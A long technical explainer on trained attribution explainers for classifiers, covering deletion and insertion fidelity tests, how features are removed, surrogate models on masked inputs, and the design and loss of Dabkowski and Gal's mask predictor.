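# Attribution explainers trained on deletion and perturbation fidelity

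## What these explainers are and what they are trained to do

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model, called the target model. An attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) mattered to the prediction. Many of these methods remove some features, run the target model again and record how much its output changes. Repeating this for every new input takes a lot of computing, so since 2017 several groups have trained a second neural network, the explainer, to output the scores directly, using the results of such removals as its training signal. The main dispute about these explainers is whether they describe the target model or merely score well on the removal test.

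In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on a photograph of several sheep, and "cow" was among its predictions. Their attribution for "cow" gave the high scores to the one black sheep. The classifier had recognised only the white sheep as sheep, possibly because its training data held few black ones.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tests an explainer on a table of 1994 United States census data. Each row describes one person by 12 features, and the target model estimates the probability that the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model outputs 0.80 for one person and 0.25 when given no information about the person. An attribution divides the difference of 0.55 among the features, perhaps +0.30 for schooling, +0.20 for weekly hours, −0.05 for age and +0.10 for the other nine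 features together. A negative score means that the feature lowered the estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this property, that the scores add up to the difference, as the closest thing the field has to a shared target. Many image methods don't require it and only rank pixels by importance.

There are no known correct attribution scores to check these against, and the methods disagree considerably. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey.

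### Why explaining one input at a time is slow

Each removal requires at least one run of the target model, and because features interact, removing them one at a time can miss much of their combined effect. A full account would cover every subset of features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. The census row has 4,096 subsets, but a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore far too many subsets to run.

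Sampling makes the job possible, but it still takes many model evaluations per explanation. RISE, the method behind the sheep example, darkens random combinations of pixels, runs the classifier on each result, and averages the masks with the class probabilities as weights. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for ResNet50. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a popular sampling method, needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy of their trained explainer. Other methods search for the best mask by gradient descent, also separately for each image. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) reports that this search normally takes more than 100 iterations, while the paper's trained network processes more than 100 images a second.

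Amortization means doing most of this computation once, during training. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines it in general terms. Let $b$ be an input and $a(b)$ the answer for that input, which takes a lot of computation to obtain. One can compute $a(b)$ separately for every $b$, or train a network $a(b;\theta)$, with parameters $\theta$, so that $a(b;\theta) \approx a(b)$. An amortized explainer is such a network whose output is an attribution. After training, it can explain a new input in one forward pass.

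The bargain pays off only if there are enough inputs to explain. If training takes time $T$, the slow method takes $t_{\text{slow}}$ per input and the explainer takes $t_{\text{fast}}$, the explainer comes out ahead after

$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{slow}} - t_{\text{fast}}}$$

inputs. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained an image explainer in about 4.5 hours. It then produced a map in 0.016 seconds, against 13.6 seconds for a method that optimises each image's map separately. The formula gives a break-even point of roughly 1,190 images. (This is clock time, and rather generous to the explainer, since training ran on four graphics cards and the per-image timings come from one.) For the 50,000 images on which they evaluated it, the slow method would need nearly eight days and the trained explainer about 13 minutes.

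One network can replace thousands of separate experiments because, as Covert and colleagues point out, similar inputs often have similar answers. What the network learns from one photograph of a sheep carries over to the next. A method like LIME, by contrast, fits a small linear model around a single input and has to start again for the next one. The network still has to be capable of expressing the answer. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a convolutional explainer for time series, trained with the FastSHAP objective, that needed an extra input channel marking position. Without it, the network converged to the average attribution, because a plain convolution treats every time step alike. An explainer also doesn't automatically carry over to other target models, and Schinagl and colleagues list retraining for each new one among the limitations of their method.

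### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced what has become the usual test of an image attribution. The test ranks the pixels by score and removes them in batches, highest first, until none are left. After each removal, it runs the target model on what remains and records the probability of the class the model originally predicted. The deletion curve plots this probability against the fraction of the image removed, and the deletion score is the area under the curve.

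Suppose an image has three equal regions and the probability starts at 0.9. Removing the regions in the order of the attribution takes it to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.1. The trapezoid rule averages the two ends of each step, which gives 0.70, 0.35 and 0.15, and each step covers a third of the horizontal axis:

$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15) = 0.40.$$

Now let a second attribution rank the same regions in the opposite order, with (again invented) probabilities along the way.

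| Ranking | Nothing removed | One third | Two thirds | Everything | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Reverse order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

Both curves start at 0.9 and finish at 0.1, since every ranking begins with the whole image and ends with none of it. Only the path in between can differ. The original order has the lower area because it removed the influential region first. (Conventions vary a little. Schinagl and colleagues average the probabilities after each removal and leave out the starting value, which would give 0.27 here. With thousands of small steps the two rules nearly agree.)

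The insertion curve instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in order of importance, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early and produces a large area under the curve. On the ImageNet photo collection with ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 for RISE. Grad-CAM, a fast method based on gradients inside the network, got 0.123 and 0.677. Researchers often rank methods based on differences of about this size.

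The argument for treating a low deletion area as a good sign is that if certain pixels caused the prediction, removing them should make the target model change it, and an attribution that found those pixels should make the change come quickly. The area is thus one measure of fidelity, which is how well an attribution accounts for the changes in a model's output when features are absent. The argument assumes that some parts of an input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies this assumption in tests that erase the top-ranked parts of an input, but does not endorse it.

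Deletion and insertion also use only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten does not change the curves. Other measures of fidelity check the sizes of the scores. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Yeh and colleagues, compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change. In the census example, schooling and weekly hours had scores of 0.30 and 0.20, so removing both should lower the output by 0.50. If it falls by only 0.35, the squared error for that removal is 0.0225. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors over many perturbations.

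### Fidelity and looking right to a person

This training does not reward a heat map for looking sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can easily be one without the other. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier outputs "car" partly because of the road the car is on. A correct attribution should then highlight the road, but a test that compares the attribution with a box somebody drew around the car would mark it down for doing so.

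Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. They are just as wary of measuring whether explanations help users at a task. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, because highlighted content words go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

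Deletion curves are appealing because they don't depend on human opinion. But they are only a proxy for faithfulness, since nobody can observe a network's reasoning process and compare the attribution with it. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), validating faithfulness is still an open problem, and researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

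### Mask predictors and regression explainers

Amortized explainers differ in how the removals used in training are chosen. A mask predictor outputs a mask, which marks what to keep and what to remove, and is rewarded in training for how that mask changes the target model's output. For example, Dabkowski and Gal's network takes a photograph and a class such as "Egyptian cat", and it scores well in training when the classifier recognises the cat from the kept region alone and no longer recognises it once that region is removed. A regression explainer instead learns to predict the measured effects of removals it did not choose. FastSHAP's training procedure, for example, draws a random subset of the features, measures the output with only those features present, and corrects the explainer when its scores for the subset don't add up to the measured change.

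An explainer trained directly on the area under the deletion curve, such as that of Schinagl and colleagues, resembles the mask predictors in this respect, because its own ranking determines the order in which pixels are deleted.

Covert and colleagues use "regression-based" only for networks that learn from attributions computed beforehand. They include CXPlain, which Schwab and Karlen (2019) trained to estimate how strongly each input affects a model's output. They classify FastSHAP as "objective-based", along with Dabkowski and Gal's mask predictor, because it needs no precomputed attributions. This is a reasonable way to sort training losses, but it doesn't separate explainers that choose the masks from those that only predict the masks' effects.

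### Two worries

The target model learned from complete photographs and census rows. Masking an input, by covering part of a photograph in grey or removing a person's age, may make it out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, and the model's output for it may mean little. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, raise this objection against explainers that query the original model after simple masking. One response is to query a surrogate model trained on masked inputs to reproduce the target's average output given the visible features. Another, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), trains a new model on data without the top-ranked features and uses its loss of accuracy as the score.

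An explainer network rewarded for changing a classifier's score may also learn to change it for the wrong reason. Dabkowski and Gal show an adversarial mask, which works through the pattern it adds to the image rather than the evidence it removes. The mask makes barely visible changes to a photograph of a tabby cat, and the classifier stops recognising the cat. They concede that a trained mask predictor could in theory learn to produce such masks, though they think it would be hard in practice. A regression explainer does not choose its training masks, so it cannot raise its score this way, but the effects it learns to predict still come from masked inputs.

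## Choosing how to remove a feature

Mask predictors and regression explainers both learn from the target model's output on masked inputs, so whoever trains them has to choose what replaces the missing features. An image classifier built for 50,176 pixels won't run on 40,000 of them. Getting its output for a photo of a dog without the dog's head, for example, requires filling the head's pixels with other values.

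*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, sets two conditions for properly removing features. Here $S$ is the set of visible features, $x_S$ their values and $\bar S$ the set of removed features. A removal method turns the target model $f$ into a value function $v(S)$, which gives the output when only the features in $S$ are present. First, $v$ must equal $f(x)$ when every feature is visible. Second, $v(S)$ must not depend on the values that the removed features had. Blurring fails the second condition, as does LIME's method for tables, which replaces a category with a *different* one and so reveals one value that the original did not have.

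### What each method leaves in or adds

The simplest method overwrites the removed features with a constant, such as black, grey or the average colour of the dataset. This erases the original values completely, but a classifier may treat the fill as evidence. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, painting a region green can suggest grass, which may raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), black patches also misled ResNet-50, which classified a flatworm photograph as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. In a table, zero is often a legitimate value. In a census row, for example, zero weekly hours describes a person without work rather than one whose hours are unknown.

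Noise has no fixed colour, and Dabkowski and Gal point out that its unpredictability makes it slightly harder for a mask to produce reliable artefacts. It still adds a texture that few photographs contain. In *Back to the Baseline* (2024), Picard, Boissin and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images containing only fill, and the network confidently predicted some class for most of the fills.

Blur adds less foreign content, but it also removes less of the original. It erases fine detail but leaves a seashore or a mountain range looking much the same. Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs and could still roughly tell what was in them.

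Another option is to fill the removed region with plausible content from a generative model. The result looks like a photograph, but the model can put back the feature that the test removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it. The generative model fills the gap using the dog and the remaining snow as context, and adds snow again. The classifier still predicts husky, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. In another of their examples, a mask of scattered random pixels and a more orderly mask led to very similar reconstructions, so the two attributions would get similar deletion scores.

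Transformers don't need a fill in place of removed features. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, one per patch, so Jain and colleagues leave out the tokens of the removed region. Words can be left out of a language model's input in the same way. Convolutional networks do need a fill, because they slide filters across a complete grid.

For tables, the usual approach is to average over many fills. Marginal removal takes the missing values from randomly chosen rows of the data, regardless of what the visible features are:

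$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional removal averages only over rows whose visible features match those of the input:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

KernelSHAP uses marginal removal by default. The replacement values carry no information about the removed ones, but this method creates impossible people, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Conditional removal avoids this, but keeps whatever the visible features imply about the hidden ones. Hiding a person's sex achieves little if the row still lists that person as a husband. Conditional removal is also hard to compute. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that when there are many features or continuous ones, too few rows match the visible values to estimate the conditional distribution.

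### How much the choice changes the results

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer. The ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content. They also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so much of the drop on a deletion curve may be a reaction to black squares. The transformer mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, but Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. It still did much better than the ResNet, and dropping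 tokens improved it further.

The bias affects explanations directly. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed, using four explanations: the ResNet's own, one from an identical network trained with another random seed, one from the transformer, and a random one. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at roughly the same rate. Masks optimised by gradient descent for each image also did no better than random, so the test could not distinguish a good explainer of this network from a useless one. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out, its own explanation did best.

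Picard and colleagues used deletion and insertion scores to test more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, with 11 different fills for the removed pixels. How the methods ranked on deletion depended heavily on the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that favours a particular method.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, apparently for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly filled image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were strongly out-of-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill, so it rewards whichever ranking gets the network out of that state fastest. (The 11 fills don't include the blurred copy from which Petsiuk and colleagues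 start their insertion test, so the 80% doesn't carry over to it directly.)

This dependence on the fill already appears in a linear model, as Picard and colleagues prove. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input $(2, 1)$, where the output is 7. With zero fill, deleting the first feature and then the second gives outputs of 1 and 0. The other order gives 6 and 0, so the first feature should rank on top. Now add random noise between 0 and 1 instead of writing zeros. The noise averages 0.5, so perturbing the first feature raises the output to 8.5 on average and perturbing the second only to 7.5. The second feature should now go first. In general the best order under zero fill depends on each weight times the feature's value, and under this noise on the weights alone. (Picard and colleagues state that the largest weight should go first under the noise. Since the noise is positive on average, the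 lowest deletion score in fact comes from starting with the smallest weight, but their conclusion that the fill decides the winner still holds.)

They also found that the more thoroughly a fill removed information, the further it pushed the image from the training data. They propose searching for an image that produces zero activations just before the network's last layer, and using that as the fill. It removes information more thoroughly and stays closer to the training data than the other fills they tested, but each target model needs its own.

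In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that how a feature is removed matters even for a trained model. They acknowledge that replacing features is unambiguously what changed such a model's output, but say that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine fine-tuning the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only the mask token, so every attribution compares the prediction with the model's output for that token. The token never occurred in the sentiment data, so that output depends largely on training settings and random initial weights, and the attribution depends on them too.

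Hase and colleagues also measured the effect by training BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds on two text classification tasks. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random and used the remaining accuracy to gauge how foreign the masked text was to the model. Every method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy came from the method. Inserting a mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed words were the two best methods. Zeroing the words' internal vectors was up to 10.45 points worse, and averaging over words from a generative model was regularly more than 10 points worse.

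Training BERT on masked copies of its data helped far more than any choice of fill. It raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on unmasked text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Training on masked text also changed the explanation scores. Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses when only the selected words are kept, so lower is better. Hase and colleagues included a crude search that draws random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. On SNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, this search averaged −1.54 points with ordinary models and 15.38 with models trained on masked text. The negative score means that the ordinary models were, on average, more confident about the fragment than about the full text. Sufficiency changed much less on the other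 datasets. Comprehensiveness, the confidence lost when the selected words are removed, was worse for this search on every dataset with the models trained on masked text, by up to 24.16 points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution inputs make fidelity scores easier to optimise, because they make it easier to find a subset of features that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. If random sampling can find these subsets in about a thousand model runs, a network trained to choose masks presumably can too.

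### Training a surrogate on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues change the target model, but an auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot. Training a surrogate to match the target's output from masked inputs leaves the target unchanged. A mask token, a value that never occurs in the data, replaces each removed feature, so the surrogate can distinguish "zero hours" from "hours unknown".

Let $m(x,S)$ be the masked input and $q_\beta(y \mid m(x,S))$ the probability that the surrogate, with parameters $\beta$, gives to class $y$. Jethani and colleagues train FastSHAP's surrogate by minimising

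$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\big\|\,q_\beta(\cdot \mid m(x,S))\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p_y \log (p_y/q_y)$ measures how far the distribution $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they are equal.

To find the optimum, fix a subset $S$ and visible values $x_S$. Many complete inputs share these values, and the surrogate receives the same masked input for all of them, so it must give them all the same answer $q$. For one complete input, the loss is

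$$\sum_y f_y(x)\log f_y(x) \;-\; \sum_y f_y(x)\log q_y .$$

The first sum doesn't involve $q$. In the second, $\log q_y$ is the same for every input that shares $x_S$, so averaging over those inputs only replaces $f_y(x)$ with its mean, $\bar f_y = \mathbb{E}[f_y(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The part that depends on $q$ is therefore

$$-\sum_y \bar f_y \log q_y \;=\; -\sum_y \bar f_y\log \bar f_y \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,q).$$

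Only the last term changes with $q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero at $q = \bar f$. So the best surrogate outputs the target's average prediction given the visible features, which is $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. For example, if the target outputs 0.9 for half of the people who match the visible part of a census row and 0.3 for the other half, the surrogate should output 0.6.

Even a perfect surrogate has a total loss above zero, because hiding features makes some of the target's variation unpredictable. The loss alone therefore doesn't show how good the surrogate is. Frye and colleagues trained theirs with squared error, which has the same optimum, and could compute the lowest possible error on one dataset. That dataset records whether people had used each of ten drugs, and the target predicts whether they had used LSD. The lowest possible error was 0.0436. The surrogate's error was 0.0441,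 compared with 0.0536 for a generative model of the conditional distribution and 0.0634 for marginal removal. On images of handwritten digits, the surrogate's error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0448 for marginal removal, but the lowest possible error is unknown.

With this derivation, $f$ only ever runs on complete, real inputs, which helps when a classifier behaves differently on perturbed ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate by race or sex on real records but switch to a harmless rule on records that look perturbed. LIME and SHAP probe a model with perturbed records, so they usually rank the harmless feature first. Surrogate training never triggers the harmless rule, because only the surrogate receives masked inputs, and it learns to copy the target's discriminatory outputs on real records. A classifier can also behave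 differently on masked inputs without anyone intending it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to output "dog" whenever an image has many random black pixels. An attribution for an image of a real dog could then largely reflect this tendency.

The protection depends on several assumptions. The complete inputs must come from the same distribution as those the classifier will face in use, since a classifier that recognised the auditor's data could still switch rules. Masks must be drawn independently of the input, or the choice of mask would carry information about the hidden values. Every subset that the explainer will later evaluate must appear in training. With limited data, the frequency of each subset matters too, although in theory it does not, and Jethani and colleagues favour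 the subsets that FastSHAP's training uses most. The surrogate also needs enough capacity and data to get close to the optimum. For rare combinations of features it has few examples to average, and any error there directly affects the attributions.

### Two features that are always equal

Even a perfect surrogate has a drawback, as a small example shows. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be binary features that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The model uses only the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the input is $(1,1)$.

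| Visible features | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. Under conditional removal, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output is 1. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so the expected output is 0.5.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders of revealing the features, and here there are two orders. Under conditional removal, whichever feature is revealed first raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets $(0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25$, and half the credit goes to a feature the model ignores. Under marginal removal, the feature the model uses adds 0.5 in either order and the ignored feature adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0.

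### Which kind of removal is right

Janzing and colleagues, whom *Explaining by Removing* cites for the benefits of marginal removal, treat attribution as a question of cause and effect. They ask whether the output changes when one input is set to another value and the rest are held fixed. Changing $x_2$ never changes the output, so on this view its score should be 0, and a score of 0.25 is a mistake about the model, however well $x_2$ predicts the output in the data.

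Frye and colleagues answer that a model's formula can be a misleading guide to its behaviour. In the same example, the model $g(x_1,x_2) = 5x_2 - 4x_1$ gives the same output as $f$ on the only two inputs that ever occur, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Marginal removal assigns it scores of −2 and 2.5, because it also runs the model on $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, where the outputs are 5 and −4. Conditional removal gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, as it must for any two models that agree on all real data. The formula for $g$ is short enough to show where the −2 comes from, but a neural network's outputs on inputs that never occur are uncontrolled, so Frye and colleagues doubt that marginal removal reliably measures even the dependence on the formula.

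They also tested this on the census data by training a network to predict income, then training it further with a penalty whenever changing a person's recorded sex changed the output. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Marginal removal gave sex an overall score of zero in the new model, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both models. The zero is a reasonable answer to Janzing's question, since changing that one entry no longer does much. But a regulator would be wrong to take it as a sign of fairness, because nearly all the decisions are the same as before. Conditional removal can mislead in the other direction. If men and women worked different hours, it could give sex a score even in a model that used only hours.

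Frye and colleagues ran another experiment in which the correct answer was known. Normal rows had 20 features that lay close to the same value, either 0 or 1, and in the outliers the first five lay close to the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal removal failed to do so in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level, because it splices together rows near 0 and rows near 1, which creates new outliers. Conditional removal failed far less often. This is strong evidence against marginal removal for strongly correlated features, though the correct answer came from how the team generated the data, which favors conditional removal.

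The disagreement is about what an attribution should describe. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its output under conditional removal approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the visible features. They checked this on the drug data by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and the gains in accuracy matched the conditional scores. They count this as a strength. But the explanation of a very accurate model then describes the data, and someone debugging one network may want to know what that network does with its inputs.

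Marginal removal seems the better choice for that purpose, provided the network behaves sensibly on spliced inputs. Results from Jain and colleagues suggest that ordinary image classifiers often don't. Conditional removal is better for finding out what information a model's decisions depend on, including through proxies. An explainer network can learn either. Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on a bank's marketing data using each of three removal methods (a surrogate, marginal removal and a constant fill), and each time it closely approximated the corresponding Shapley values. An explainer's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its removal method was the right one.

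## Training a network to predict masks

Dabkowski and Gal introduced a mask predictor in 2017, and later ones mostly keep its design and change a term or two of the loss. The explainer outputs a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. In training, the target model runs once with only the marked region visible and once with that region removed. The loss combines the two outputs into a single number, and backpropagation passes its gradient through the target model, whose weights stay fixed, to the explainer.

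The paper's title calls the classifier a black box, but this procedure needs gradients from it, so an auditor who can only send inputs and read off predictions couldn't use it. After training, the explainer no longer needs the target model at all. (The gradient can pass because the mask values are fractional. Explainers that make a yes-or-no choice for each feature need other tools, such as policy-gradient training.)

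### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal start by defining the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region is tiny and shows little more than parts of one seal's face and whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier is over 90% confident that it is a seal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from every seal.

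They want one mask that does both jobs, and the explainer learns to minimise

$$L(M) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M) - \log f_c\big(\Phi(X,M)\big) + \lambda_3\, f_c\big(\Phi(X,1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}.$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $M$ the mask and $f_c$ the target model's probability for the chosen class $c$. $\Phi(X,M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1-M)$ mixes the photograph with a fill image $A$, pixel by pixel, so a mask value of 0.3 gives 30% photograph and 70% fill. $\mathrm{TV}(M)$, the total variation, sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values and penalises rough masks. $\mathrm{AV}(M)$ is the average mask value and penalises large masks. The third term is low when the classifier gives the class a high probability from the kept region, and the fourth is low when it gives the class a low probability from the rest of the photograph. For ImageNet, Dabkowski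 and Gal set $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8 when it sees only the kept region and 0.1 when that region is removed. The preserving term is then $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$, so perfect preservation would reduce it by only 0.22. The destroying term is $5 \times 0.1^{0.3} = 2.51$. Lowering the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce this term to 1.26, and that reduction of 1.25 is more than five times the reduction from perfect preservation.

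| Probability of the class after removal | Destroying term |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.84 |
| 0.1 | 2.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 |

The exponent causes this. Without it, lowering the class probability from 0.9 to 0.1 would gain 4, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 would gain only 0.45. With it, more than half of the gain from lowering the probability from 0.9 to zero comes below 0.1, where the classifier has usually stopped predicting the class. Dabkowski and Gal chose an exponent below 1 to reach these very small probabilities. The preserving term dominates only when the kept region is unrecognisable, since raising that region's class probability from 0.01 to 0.1 gains 2.30.

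Training therefore rewards the explainer for covering all the evidence for a class, even faint traces. In the seal photograph, the mask must cover all the seals, and may also need to cover water or ice if the classifier associates them with seals. This helps explain why the masks tend to outline whole objects instead of the few pixels that would suffice.

The loss also rewards lowering the class probability after no evidence is left in the image. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give each class 0.001, and going below that can still reduce the loss by up to 0.63. This requires evidence for another class, which can come from the remaining background, but also from the fill or the pattern of the mask.

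The area term is puzzlingly weak. $\mathrm{AV}(M)$ lies between 0 and 1, so with a weight of 0.001 it adds only 0.001 more to the loss for a mask over the whole photograph than for an empty one. A mask over the whole photograph has no roughness, keeps all the evidence, and leaves only fill when inverted, so it would nearly minimize the loss without showing which parts of the photograph matter.

The smoothness term as printed is a further problem, because it is a sum over pixels with a weight of 10. A 100 by 100 pixel square has about 400 neighbouring pairs along its edge, so a hard edge would add 4,000 to the loss, and an edge spread over four pixels would still add about 1,000. The other terms could not fall enough to offset that. Training on the printed formula should therefore give uniform masks, but the published ones are tight and sharp.

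The terms must have had a different scale in practice, which the paper doesn't explain. One guess is that the area term was a sum over the 56 × 56 values that the network outputs, and the smoothness term an average over them. A full mask would then add 3.1 to the loss and a typical outline a few tenths, which would fit the size of the other terms. Anyone who reuses the published weights should first check how large each term becomes.

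### The explainer network and its training

The explainer is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to coarse feature maps and then enlarges them again, adding back finer detail at each step. For the shrinking half, Dabkowski and Gal use a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and keep its weights frozen. Its coarsest map divides the photograph into 7 × 7 positions, each described by a vector $X_{ij}$. The class selector is another vector $C_s$, which the network learns for each class. A filter then computes

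$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\sigma\big(X_{ij}^{\top} C_s\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Positions that match the class pass through nearly unchanged and the others fade. The enlarging half refines this rough localisation into a mask of 56 × 56 values, and simple interpolation stretches it to the size of the photograph. The stretching also smooths the mask, which makes fine adversarial patterns harder to form.

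Dabkowski and Gal trained one explainer for each of three target models, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, on 250,000 photographs. All three explainers use the same frozen encoder, which was already trained to classify images. A mask could therefore reflect what the encoder learned about a class more than what the target model learned. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, they trained the explainer from random weights and still got clear masks, so clear masks don't depend on a pretrained encoder. They acknowledge that the explainer might have biases of its own and leave studying them to future work.

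When the explainer was always given the correct class during training, it ignored the selector and masked the dominant object. To prevent this, training used a fake class in 30% of cases and applied only the area penalty to them. The explainer can lower its loss on these cases only by outputting an empty mask, so it has to use the selector to distinguish them. Given the class "Irish setter" and a photograph without one, the trained explainer outputs no mask.

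This remedy makes the explainer less useful for studying a classifier's mistakes, because the fake-label cases don't involve the target model. If "cow" were the fake class for the photograph of sheep described earlier, training would push the explainer towards an empty mask, even though the classifier found some evidence for a cow.

The fill $A$ also changes each time the loss masks an image. Half of the time it is a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise it is a random colour with added noise. A mask that works only against grey will fail when the next fill is orange. Dabkowski and Gal report that varying the fill greatly improved the masks, but they give no figures. Both kinds of fill are still out-of-distribution for the classifier.

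### Scoring a mask by cropping

Smoothing the mask and varying the fill make artifacts harder to produce but do not rule them out. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimised a separate mask for each image and found that optimising simple versions of such losses strongly tends to produce artifacts. In one example, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the picture. In another, the mask drew sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole. They reduced the problem by optimising a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalising roughness and shifting the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search.

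Dabkowski and Gal therefore score a finished mask without applying it to the image. They find the tightest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, crop the original photograph to it, resize the crop and give it to the classifier. If the crop covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the class gets probability $p$, the score is

$$s(a,p) = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log p,$$

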